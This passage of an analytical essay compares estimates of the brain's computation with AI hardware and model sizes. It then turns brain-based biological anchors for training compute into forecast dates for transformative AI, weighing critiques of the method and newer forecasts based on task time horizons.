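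Running many copies at once is much easier. At 15 tokens per second each, 680 copies of V4-Pro together perform 10^15 FLOP/s. Adding up their FLOP/s makes little sense if they are answering unrelated customers. It is reasonable if they are agents that have divided up one project and pass results to each other, but then the fair comparison is probably with a team of people.

The same problem comes up in attempts to count AI systems as individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that might entitle them to moral consideration. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might provide the conversation for a hundred virtual friends, and he counts these as a hundred individuals because users see them that way. Counting operations instead would avoid having to decide where one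 individual ends and the next begins, but Shiller points out that we would then need some sense of how to interpret the numbers. If the hundred friends ran on V4-Pro and all talked at once at 15 tokens per second each, they would use 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a seventh of the figure for a brain.

Counting AI workers by their output of words can give a very different number from counting them by FLOP/s. Davidson estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the computers that had trained it. He divided a training compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP by 115 days to get 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and assumed that each token takes 10^12 FLOP. That gives 3 million tokens per second, or 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. By Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the same computers have the computing power of 3,000 brains, so the count based on words is 100 times larger.

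### Hardware that passed the brain's figure

In 2008 Roadrunner, built by IBM for Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first supercomputer to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2022 Nvidia introduced the H100, a single accelerator with about the same peak speed, though for less precise arithmetic. That speed alone did not enable either machine to do what a person does.

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gives the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, as 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 400 times his central figure for the brain. He adds that to match the brain's abilities, a computer would also need enough memory and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between memory and processor. Somebody would also have to create the software, and he does not discuss how hard that would be.

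Brain-level FLOP/s is thus closer to a minimum requirement than to a sufficient one, and even the minimum is uncertain because better methods might need less. A Roadrunner a hundred times faster would have made little difference in 2008, because nobody knew how to train a model like GPT-3.

### Storing and reading 100 trillion parameters

At one byte per parameter, the hypothetical dense model takes up 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs

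100 terabytes / 80 gigabytes = 1,250 accelerators

simply to hold its weights. Three would be enough for the arithmetic at 15 tokens per second.

To produce a token, the accelerators have to read every weight from memory. According to Olin-Ammentorp, an H100 can read up to 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all 80 gigabytes of its memory takes 24 milliseconds. If every accelerator holds a slice of every layer, they can all read at the same time, and the model can produce at most 41 tokens per second. If each holds different layers, they have to read one after another, and a single token takes 30 seconds.

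The arithmetic for one token takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which 1,250 accelerators at 10^15 FLOP/s each could finish in 0.16 milliseconds. Even in the better arrangement, reading takes 150 times as long as the arithmetic, not counting the time the accelerators need to exchange results.

The same calculation for all four systems gives the number of H100s each would need to serve one user at 15 tokens per second. A fraction means the system would need only part of one H100's time.

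| System | For the arithmetic | For reading the weights | For storing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 3 |
| BaGuaLu | 0.00006 | 0.009 | 2,175 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0015 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Dense model (hypothetical) | 3 | 455 | 1,250 |

Storage is the largest requirement in every row. For a single user, a mixture of experts saves bandwidth but not storage. BaGuaLu needs more accelerators than the 100-trillion-parameter dense model, although it does a fifty-thousandth of the arithmetic.

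### Precision and peak speed

A FLOP can involve numbers of any precision. Roadrunner's score used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, while the H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers, which carry three or four. With 64-bit numbers, an H100 reaches about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or a fifteenth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. With 8-bit numbers, it reaches about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or twice Carlsmith's figure.

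Low precision is probably the fairer choice. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse stores 4.7 bits, so imitating one would not need 64-bit arithmetic. Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, thinks that learning takes about 5 to 8 bits per parameter and that a trained network can run on fewer. Lower precision also reduces the memory needed. The hypothetical model would need 2,500 accelerators at 16 bits per parameter and 625 at 4 bits.

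Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing the arithmetic a model performs, which is calculated from its active parameters and tokens, with a chip's advertised speed, which is the most it could perform. V4-Pro fills 20 H100s, whose combined peak is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but it performs only 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s while serving one user at 15 tokens per second. Compared with an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the same machines are correctly described as 20 times above it by peak speed or 680 times below it by arithmetic performed. The second comparison is the better match, because estimates of the brain's computation usually start from how often its synapses actually transmit signals rather than their maximum rate.

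### Is memory traffic the real gap?

Cannell argues that the brain's advantage lies in how it moves data. Most AI developers use graphics chips, or GPUs, as accelerators. He estimates that one GPU from 2021 has enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. He also puts Nvidia's output for 2021 at 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equal to 5 million brains. Measured by memory, that output would equal fewer than 5,000 brains on his figures.

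A GPU has to move data between its memory and its processor, and the processor can do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. In the brain, the synapse that stores a connection's strength also applies it to the signal, so the ratio is close to one to one. Engineers call chips that imitate this arrangement neuromorphic.

GPUs get around the problem by using each weight many times after fetching it. Multiplying an N by N grid of weights by one list of N numbers takes 2N^2 FLOP, or two per weight. Multiplying it by N lists takes 2N^3 FLOP, or 2N per weight, but the chip still fetches each weight only once. This is why companies process requests in batches, with each user's token supplying one list. A person has only one stream of thought, so a machine that had to think like a single person would get little benefit from batching.

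Moving the weights also takes energy. Cannell calculates that sending 10^15 bits over the three centimetres between a GPU's memory and its processor uses almost 3,000 joules. Doing that 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, while the whole brain runs on about 20 watts. The brain only has to send each neuron's output over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than connections. By the same calculation, reading the hypothetical model's 100 terabytes 15 times a second would take 36 kilowatts.

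One way to test the argument is to compare brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this with a benchmark that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS). A computer searches a large random network by following every link, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. The brain's equivalent is the number of signals its synapses transmit each second. With 10^14 synapses and the average firing rate of 0.7 per second that Olin-Ammentorp uses, this gives 7 × 10^13 TEPS.

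Fugaku scored just over 10^14 in the 2021 Graph 500 ranking, which uses this benchmark. It therefore equals about 400 brains in arithmetic but only one or two in communication. This supports Cannell's claim that FLOP/s overstates computers' capability relative to the brain's, but it also means that at least one computer has passed the brain on the measure that should favour the brain.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes quotes Cannell's ratio of 1,000 to one but disputes how much data there is to move. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, assuming researchers first spend a few years making the software efficient. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, reads 1,000 gigabytes per second. If an adult brain holds only 10 gigabytes of learned information, as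 Byrnes first estimated, the card could read all of it 100 times a second.

Byrnes also doubts that thinking requires reading everything in memory. Someone who looks at a painting may fail to connect it with a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing, and then sees the likeness at once. A mind that searched its whole memory several times a second would not need the hint. He infers that most of what a person knows is inactive at any moment. Mixture-of-experts models already do something similar. V4-Pro, for example, reads about 3 per cent of its weights for each token.

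Byrnes's argument depends on his estimate of how much the brain stores. He now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes, which the card could read ten times a second but which wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed. He has kept his original probabilities. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits and gets 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of the largest accelerator in a survey of 170. Byrnes is estimating what a brain has learned, while Olin-Ammentorp is estimating what its synapses could hold, and it isn't clear which of these a machine would have to match. Byrnes lists a mistake about memory as one of the more likely ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

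If Cannell is right that compactly stored knowledge takes more computation to use, the brain, which stores knowledge less compactly, should do more thinking per operation than GPT-3. Byrnes tried to check this by assuming that a tenth of the cortex does the same kind of work as GPT-3, that the whole cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. A thought then takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which makes GPT-3 ten times more efficient. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, the two passes take about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Treating one token as one thought is also a guess, and a different guess could easily reverse the result.

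Batching answers part of Cannell's argument in practice. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person uses about 6 joules per word, from a brain that runs on 20 watts and speaks 200 words a minute. In public tests, a group of 12 language models used less than that. He describes a model's energy per token as

E = (mb + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in a batch, m is the energy for processing one request and k is the energy for loading the weights. With one request, the user bears the whole of k. With 100, each bears a hundredth. The cost is a longer wait between tokens, and the machine needs enough users to fill the batches. The models in the tests were also far smaller than the brain, so the result says little about what a brain-sized network would use.

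For a company with many customers, memory traffic is mostly a matter of cost. Even the 36 kilowatts needed for a single unshared stream would cost $3.60 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 1,250 accelerators would cost about $31 million at $25,000 each, a typical price for such chips in recent years. Large AI companies have owned bigger clusters for years. Cannell's argument helps explain why the brain needs so little power, but it can't fully explain why machines have lacked the brain's abilities, because companies could have bought the missing memory.

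## Turning training compute into dates

An accelerator that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Joe Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, is useless without a trained model to run on it, and training takes a total amount of computation. The largest known total belongs to Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025 and which took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. One accelerator at 10^15 FLOP/s would need

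5 × 10^26 / 10^15 = 5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 16,000 years

A forecaster who starts from the brain's FLOP/s therefore needs two more numbers before getting a date: the training compute that a human-level system requires, and the yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The formula for parameter counts works here too, with a yearly growth factor in place of the doubling time:

date = start + log(required compute / current compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

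Researchers can estimate the growth factor from past models, but nobody knows the required compute. The best-known attempt to guess it is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra associates it with the world economy growing by about 30 per cent a year instead of 3.

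### From the brain to a training run

A biological anchor is an amount of computation derived from the brain, a human life or evolution, used as a guess at what training such a system requires. Cotra used six and put most weight on three that treat the future system as a scaled-up neural network. For these she proceeded as follows:

1. She took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. The model would thus run at 10^16 FLOP/s when working at human speed.
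2. From that rate she estimated the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14.
3. From the number of parameters she estimated how many pieces of training data the model would need, using the relationship between size and data in existing models.
4. She multiplied the number of pieces by the computation each would take.

Written as a formula, this is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per second at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size. Cotra used an α of about 0.8, so a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as much data.

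H is the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for the amount of experience that makes up one piece of training data. Feedback comes after about a second when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take years when it is learning to run a company. Cotra considered H her greatest source of uncertainty and made a separate anchor for each of three ranges. The short one has a median of 32 seconds, the medium one about nine hours and the long one about a year.

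With a short horizon, her median for the training compute is 10^31 FLOP. Dividing by F and H gives the number of pieces of data this implies:

10^31 / (10^16 × 32) ≈ 3 × 10^13

With longer horizons, each piece takes far more compute. The median rises to 3 × 10^34 FLOP for the medium horizon and 10^38 for the long one. Cotra thought the medium horizon the most likely because she expected developers to find ways to teach long-term skills without running a model through years of consequences for every lesson, such as breaking long tasks into parts or having people judge early steps.

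### The parameter count inside the FLOP estimate

The second step brings back the number that a comparison in FLOP was meant to avoid. Cotra reasoned that common network designs perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and that a model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second to keep up with a person. Together these give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter, or 10^13 to 10^17 parameters for a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s. She settled on a ratio of about 30:

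10^16 / 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

This is close to the number of synapses in the brain, though Cotra had not set out to match it. The two agree partly because she based her range of 0.1 to 10 inputs per second in part on how often a synapse transmits a signal, which is between 0.1 and 2 times per second. The model's ratio of computation to parameters therefore resembles the brain's.

A dense model running at 15 tokens per second also performs 30 FLOP per second for each parameter. Cotra noted that mixtures of experts break the rule. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, performs only 0.9 FLOP per second for each parameter it stores at that speed. At 10^16 FLOP/s, a model with the same ratio would have about 10^16 parameters and, under Cotra's formula, would need about 16 times as much training data as the dense model. Counting only active parameters brings the ratio back to 30, but the formula was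 fitted to dense networks, and active parameters alone may not determine how much data a sparse model needs.

For dense models, the rule DeepMind found in 2022, 20 tokens per parameter, offers a check on Cotra's short-horizon figure. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, training takes

6 × 3 × 10^14 × 20 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP

which is almost exactly her median. So the short-horizon anchor amounts to a compute-optimal language model with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The two longer-horizon anchors add a cost that no parameter count contains.

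### Genome, lifetime and evolution

Cotra's other three anchors rely less on existing neural networks. The genome anchor keeps the running speed of 10^16 FLOP/s but gives the model only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome, on the theory that evolution searched through compact instructions for building brains rather than through all possible brains. Each piece of data is about five years long on average, and the median estimate of training compute is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, since it would perform millions of FLOP per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most about 100. She found the anchor more useful as a hint about how little of a model's learning needs long horizons.

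The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and the evolution anchor from the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. For evolution, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. They lived over roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is

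10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

A later reworking of this estimate gave an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The calculation does not use the human brain's FLOP/s, because worms far outnumber people in it.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
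| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra makes clear that the weights are her own judgement. Each median comes from a distribution that spans many factors of ten. All of the figures estimate the compute needed to train with 2020 algorithms, and she expected them to fall as algorithms improved.

### When training passed a human lifetime

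The lifetime anchor has the simplest arithmetic and is the only one that the largest training runs have already passed in its raw form. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Grok 4's training took 500 times as much compute as 10^24 FLOP. Extending the recent trend backwards implies that the largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2021. No AI system has made the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year, so 10^24 FLOP was evidently not enough to do this with the methods developers were using.

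A lifetime's computation may still be enough with better methods. If Carlsmith's figure is right, every adult learned with about that much, although evolution gave them a head start as babies with faces, language and moving objects. The figure could also be too low. Carlsmith considered values from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. At the top of that range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times as much.

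Grok 4 isn't a test of Cotra's version of the anchor either, because she never expected 10^24 FLOP to be enough. She multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that models already needed far more experience than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3's training was equivalent to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, to 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Another reason was that she had compared human inventions with their counterparts in nature. The comparison suggested that people use 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources as nature to make something, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run it.

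That put the median at 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then reasoned that if such small amounts sufficed, some company would already have spent the money. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27, and ended with a median of 10^28. The largest training runs should pass that in 2027 if the trend continues. The anchor would then lose much of its support, but it would not be refuted, because half of its probability lies above the median.

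### Dates from the growth of training compute

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with a margin of error of four- to sixfold. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the date for a dense, compute-optimal model with 100 trillion parameters, which needs 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, is

log(1.2 × 10^30 / 5 × 10^26) / log(5) ≈ 4.8 years

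or spring 2030. For 10^35 FLOP, a round figure near Cotra's medium-horizon median, the wait is 11.9 years, and for evolution's 10^41 it is 20.5.

Better algorithms bring these dates forward because they reach a given performance with less computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early-2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, uses Epoch AI's figure of threefold algorithmic progress a year. Multiplied by fivefold annual growth in computation, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The last column of the table assumes slower growth in computation after mid-2030 and no algorithmic progress. Dates are rounded to the nearest year.

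| Target | FLOP | 5× a year | 5× a year and algorithms 3× | 5× until mid-2030, then 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Dense model, 100 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10^30 | 2030 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2032 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2035 | 2031 | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2037 | 2032 | 2047 |
| Round figure | 10^35 | 2037 | 2033 | 2050 |
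| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2042 | 2035 | 2061 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2046 | 2038 | 2073 |

The second column of dates counts algorithmic progress only from mid-2025. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so by the time of Grok 4 there had already been five years of progress. At threefold a year that makes

3^5 = 243

and brings the dates for her anchors forward by another two years. The medium-horizon anchor then moves from 2032 to 2030. For the dense model, "2028" means the year in which a company could match its performance with less computation. The model itself would still take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train.

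An error in the brain's FLOP/s matters surprisingly little. If the true figure is ten times higher, the lifetime anchor rises tenfold and its date moves by

log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.4 years

The effect is larger for the neural-network anchors. A model that runs at a higher rate also has more parameters and needs more data, so a tenfold error in the rate changes the training compute by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 60, and the date by about two and a half years. The choice of anchor matters much more. The evolution anchor requires 10^17 times as much compute as the raw human lifetime anchor, a gap that takes 24 years to cross at fivefold annual growth. The choice matters less if growth is faster, since crossing the same gap takes about 14 years at 15-fold annual growth.

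The starting point is uncertain as well. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have put the largest run of mid-2026 at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The companies do not publish their totals, and one outside estimate for the largest language models of 2026 is 1.3 × 10^27. If that is right, every date in the first column moves back by about five months. Hardware is unlikely to be what held them back. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform

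1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

in 100 days, ten times Grok 4's total.

### Can fivefold growth last?

Growth in training compute comes from spending more money, getting more computation per dollar and training for longer. The cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together these two trends multiply to 5.2-fold a year, which alone roughly accounts for the fivefold annual growth in training compute in recent years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a company that trains for years finishes with outdated chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects this limit to slow compute growth after 2027.

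Money is the more serious limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that growth of 4.6-fold a year could continue until 2030, when the computers for the largest training run would cost $200 billion. After that, it projects that investment will grow by only 20 per cent a year because power and chips are limited. Two other scenarios show how uncertain this is. In one, disappointing results stop investment at about $30 billion. In the other, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and put $1 trillion into a single cluster by 2030.

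Continuing the old trend beyond 2030 soon becomes impossible. Investment in the largest cluster has grown about threefold a year. From $200 billion in 2030, seven more years at that rate would bring it to

$200 billion × 3^7 ≈ $440 trillion

which is almost four times the present annual output of the world economy. The date of 2037 for 10^35 FLOP, and all later ones in the first column, therefore describe training runs that nobody could pay for unless AI had already made the world much richer.

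The last column of the table includes the slowdown. If investment grows by 20 per cent a year after mid-2030 and performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent, training compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.49 ≈ 1.8 a year. The date for 10^35 FLOP is then 12 years later, about 2050, and the date for the evolution anchor is 27 years later, 2073. The dates for targets below 10^30 FLOP hardly change, so the choice of anchor affects the date far more if growth slows.

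There are already signs that growth is slowing. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. A company can still increase its training compute faster than that for a while by getting a larger share of the chips or running fewer other jobs on them. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the company's plans imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year until 2027. Neither rate can support fivefold yearly growth in training compute for long, unless chips improve very quickly or companies give more of their capacity to a single training run.

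Algorithmic progress could make up for much of the slowdown. If it stays at threefold a year, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year after 2030 and could reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2034. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which need the same chips. Transformer reports that companies use a lot of computation to work out which training recipes are worth scaling up. If the supply of chips grows more slowly, algorithmic progress might slow too.

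Grok 4 also shows why a FLOP total is an imperfect guide to ability. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had made.

### How the forecast moved with other inputs

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of price, spending and algorithmic progress, and estimated a chance of about 46 per cent that enough computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. Her own median date was 2050.

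Her forecast for hardware was remarkably good. The default inputs to her model put the largest training run of 2025 at $1 billion, with 4 × 10^17 FLOP for each dollar:

10^9 × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Growth in training compute, however, has differed from Cotra's assumptions. Cotra assumes that, after 2025, spending doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the leading economy's output, while the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Together these make training compute grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Ignoring the limit on spending and assuming no better algorithms, training compute would reach the medium-horizon target of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2054, compared with 2037 if it grew fivefold a year.

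Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was further off. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly improve their score on a task that no system has yet done. Her inputs amount to progress of about 30 per cent a year, but the rate for frontier models has been closer to 200 per cent. Astral Codex Ten identifies this gap as the main reason her date was too late. The hardest tasks still left plenty of room for improvement, unlike matching AlexNet, which had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

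In August 2022 Cotra updated some of her inputs and brought her median forward to 2040. The following year Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. This feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but in Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold. With the higher figure, Davidson's model gives 2030.

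Other forecasters' inputs moved the date in the opposite direction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers on prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and kept her anchors. The model then gave a 35 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100.

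The difference came largely from spending. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $35 million, 29 times less than Cotra had assumed, and expected spending to double only about every eight years. At 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $35 million buys 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of Grok 4's total. They also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but not enough to compensate. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had shown some of the superforecasters' predictions to be wrong, although they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

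In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave even later dates for transformative AI than the model's output with these inputs, so at least some of them must have doubted the anchors as well.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works" in the subtitle, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is weak evidence of the amount the other needs. Nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer can draw 20 watts, as the brain does. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computation at 10^13 operations per second and expected machines to match people around 2010.

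The comparison with watts is a good argument against treating any single anchor as the required amount. It is weaker against Cotra, who spread her estimate over 17 orders of magnitude and based her most heavily weighted anchors on what neural networks had needed in practice. Similarly, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky thought that much of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI.

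Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete. Before the Wright brothers, nobody could have predicted from engine power when people would fly, because nobody yet knew how to build an aeroplane. A steady yearly percentage for algorithmic progress can't account for an advance like that. Astral Codex Ten sees no such break up to 2026. Models have kept improving fairly predictably with computation, and the largest change since 2020, training them to reason at length, was too small to upset a calculation that spans a dozen orders of magnitude.

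Even so, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would take that long, researchers would find something better first, so he expected an earlier date either way. Existing methods then progressed faster than Cotra had assumed.

Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the anchors in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful, because it narrows the range of reasonable dates even if it can't be used to identify a single one. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding to guide it. If developers could afford as much computation as evolution used, it would be surprising if they still couldn't produce intelligence like ours.

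This argument gives an approximate upper limit at best. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems. Evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and simulating one in enough detail could take far more computation than simulating their nervous systems. The human lifetime estimate isn't a firm lower limit either, because a better method than the brain's might need less computation. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that the requirement is higher than all the anchors.

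In a different critique, which Astral Codex Ten discusses at length, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that any anchor becomes affordable after enough years of falling chip prices, so the elaborate model might add little to the assumption that prices will keep falling. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs determined most of the result, but the details of the criticism have aged badly, since chip prices were one of the things Cotra forecast well. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reached the related conclusion that Cotra's range of dates was narrower than her real uncertainty, because she had used fixed values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices.

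Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, objected that affordable training compute is only one of many requirements. They listed ten steps, including algorithms, cheap operation, robots, enough chips and power, and the absence of a major war or depression. They gave each step a probability between 16 and 95 per cent, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied these to get a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

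Multiplying this many probabilities makes the result very sensitive to each guess. Ten steps at 60 per cent each give a 0.6 per cent chance that all succeed, while ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. Each probability should also assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, which people find hard to imagine. For example, a world that already had software able to do almost any job would probably try much harder than today's to build chips and power stations.

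Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability, 16 per cent, to running a system that can replace a worker at less than $25 an hour. This step depends directly on the brain's FLOP/s. If the figure is 10^15, one accelerator at about $3 an hour is fast enough, so the hardware is already cheap enough. If it is 10^17, the system would need 100 accelerators, at $300 an hour. With performance per dollar growing by 49 per cent a year, that cost would fall below $25 in a little over six years. The step would be as unlikely as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought only if the brain's figure were much higher, or if future AI systems turned out to need far more computation than brains do.

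### What forecasters extrapolate in 2026

By 2026 most forecasters had stopped deriving the required compute from biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's framework but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. His group, the AI Futures Project, now relies heavily on the research organisation METR's measurements of what AI systems can do.

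METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the horizon at 80 per cent success was about 186 minutes. To get a date, a forecaster chooses a horizon that would matter and counts the doublings. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,000 minutes:

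log2(10,000 / 186) ≈ 5.75 doublings

If the horizon doubles every four months, the AI Futures Project's default, that takes 23 months and gives March 2028. If it doubles every 175 days, a slower rate fitted to the same kind of data, the date is early 2029. The group has guessed that AI could begin to speed up its own development substantially at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, although the corresponding horizon on METR's tasks might be quite different.

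The time-horizon forecast also needs a target, and a working month is no better established than 100 trillion parameters or 10^35 FLOP. But time horizon is a better measure to extrapolate, because a system has to complete the tasks to get a longer one, while a company can add parameters that do nothing or waste FLOP on a poor training method. It is still uncertain whether success on well-defined software tasks carries over to messier work, and whether the trend continues from hours to months.

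Cotra's horizon length is how much experience makes up one piece of training data, while METR's time horizon is how long a task the finished model can do, measured by how long it takes people. The two are easily confused, and Astral Codex Ten treats them as comparable when it concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours without being transformative. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, which is about as short as a horizon can be, yet these models can complete tasks that take hours. This is some evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra expected, although developers now also train models on longer tasks.

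Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score, so it doesn't rely on one kind of task. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A forecaster can extend this trend too, but nobody knows which score corresponds to human ability, let alone to transformative AI.
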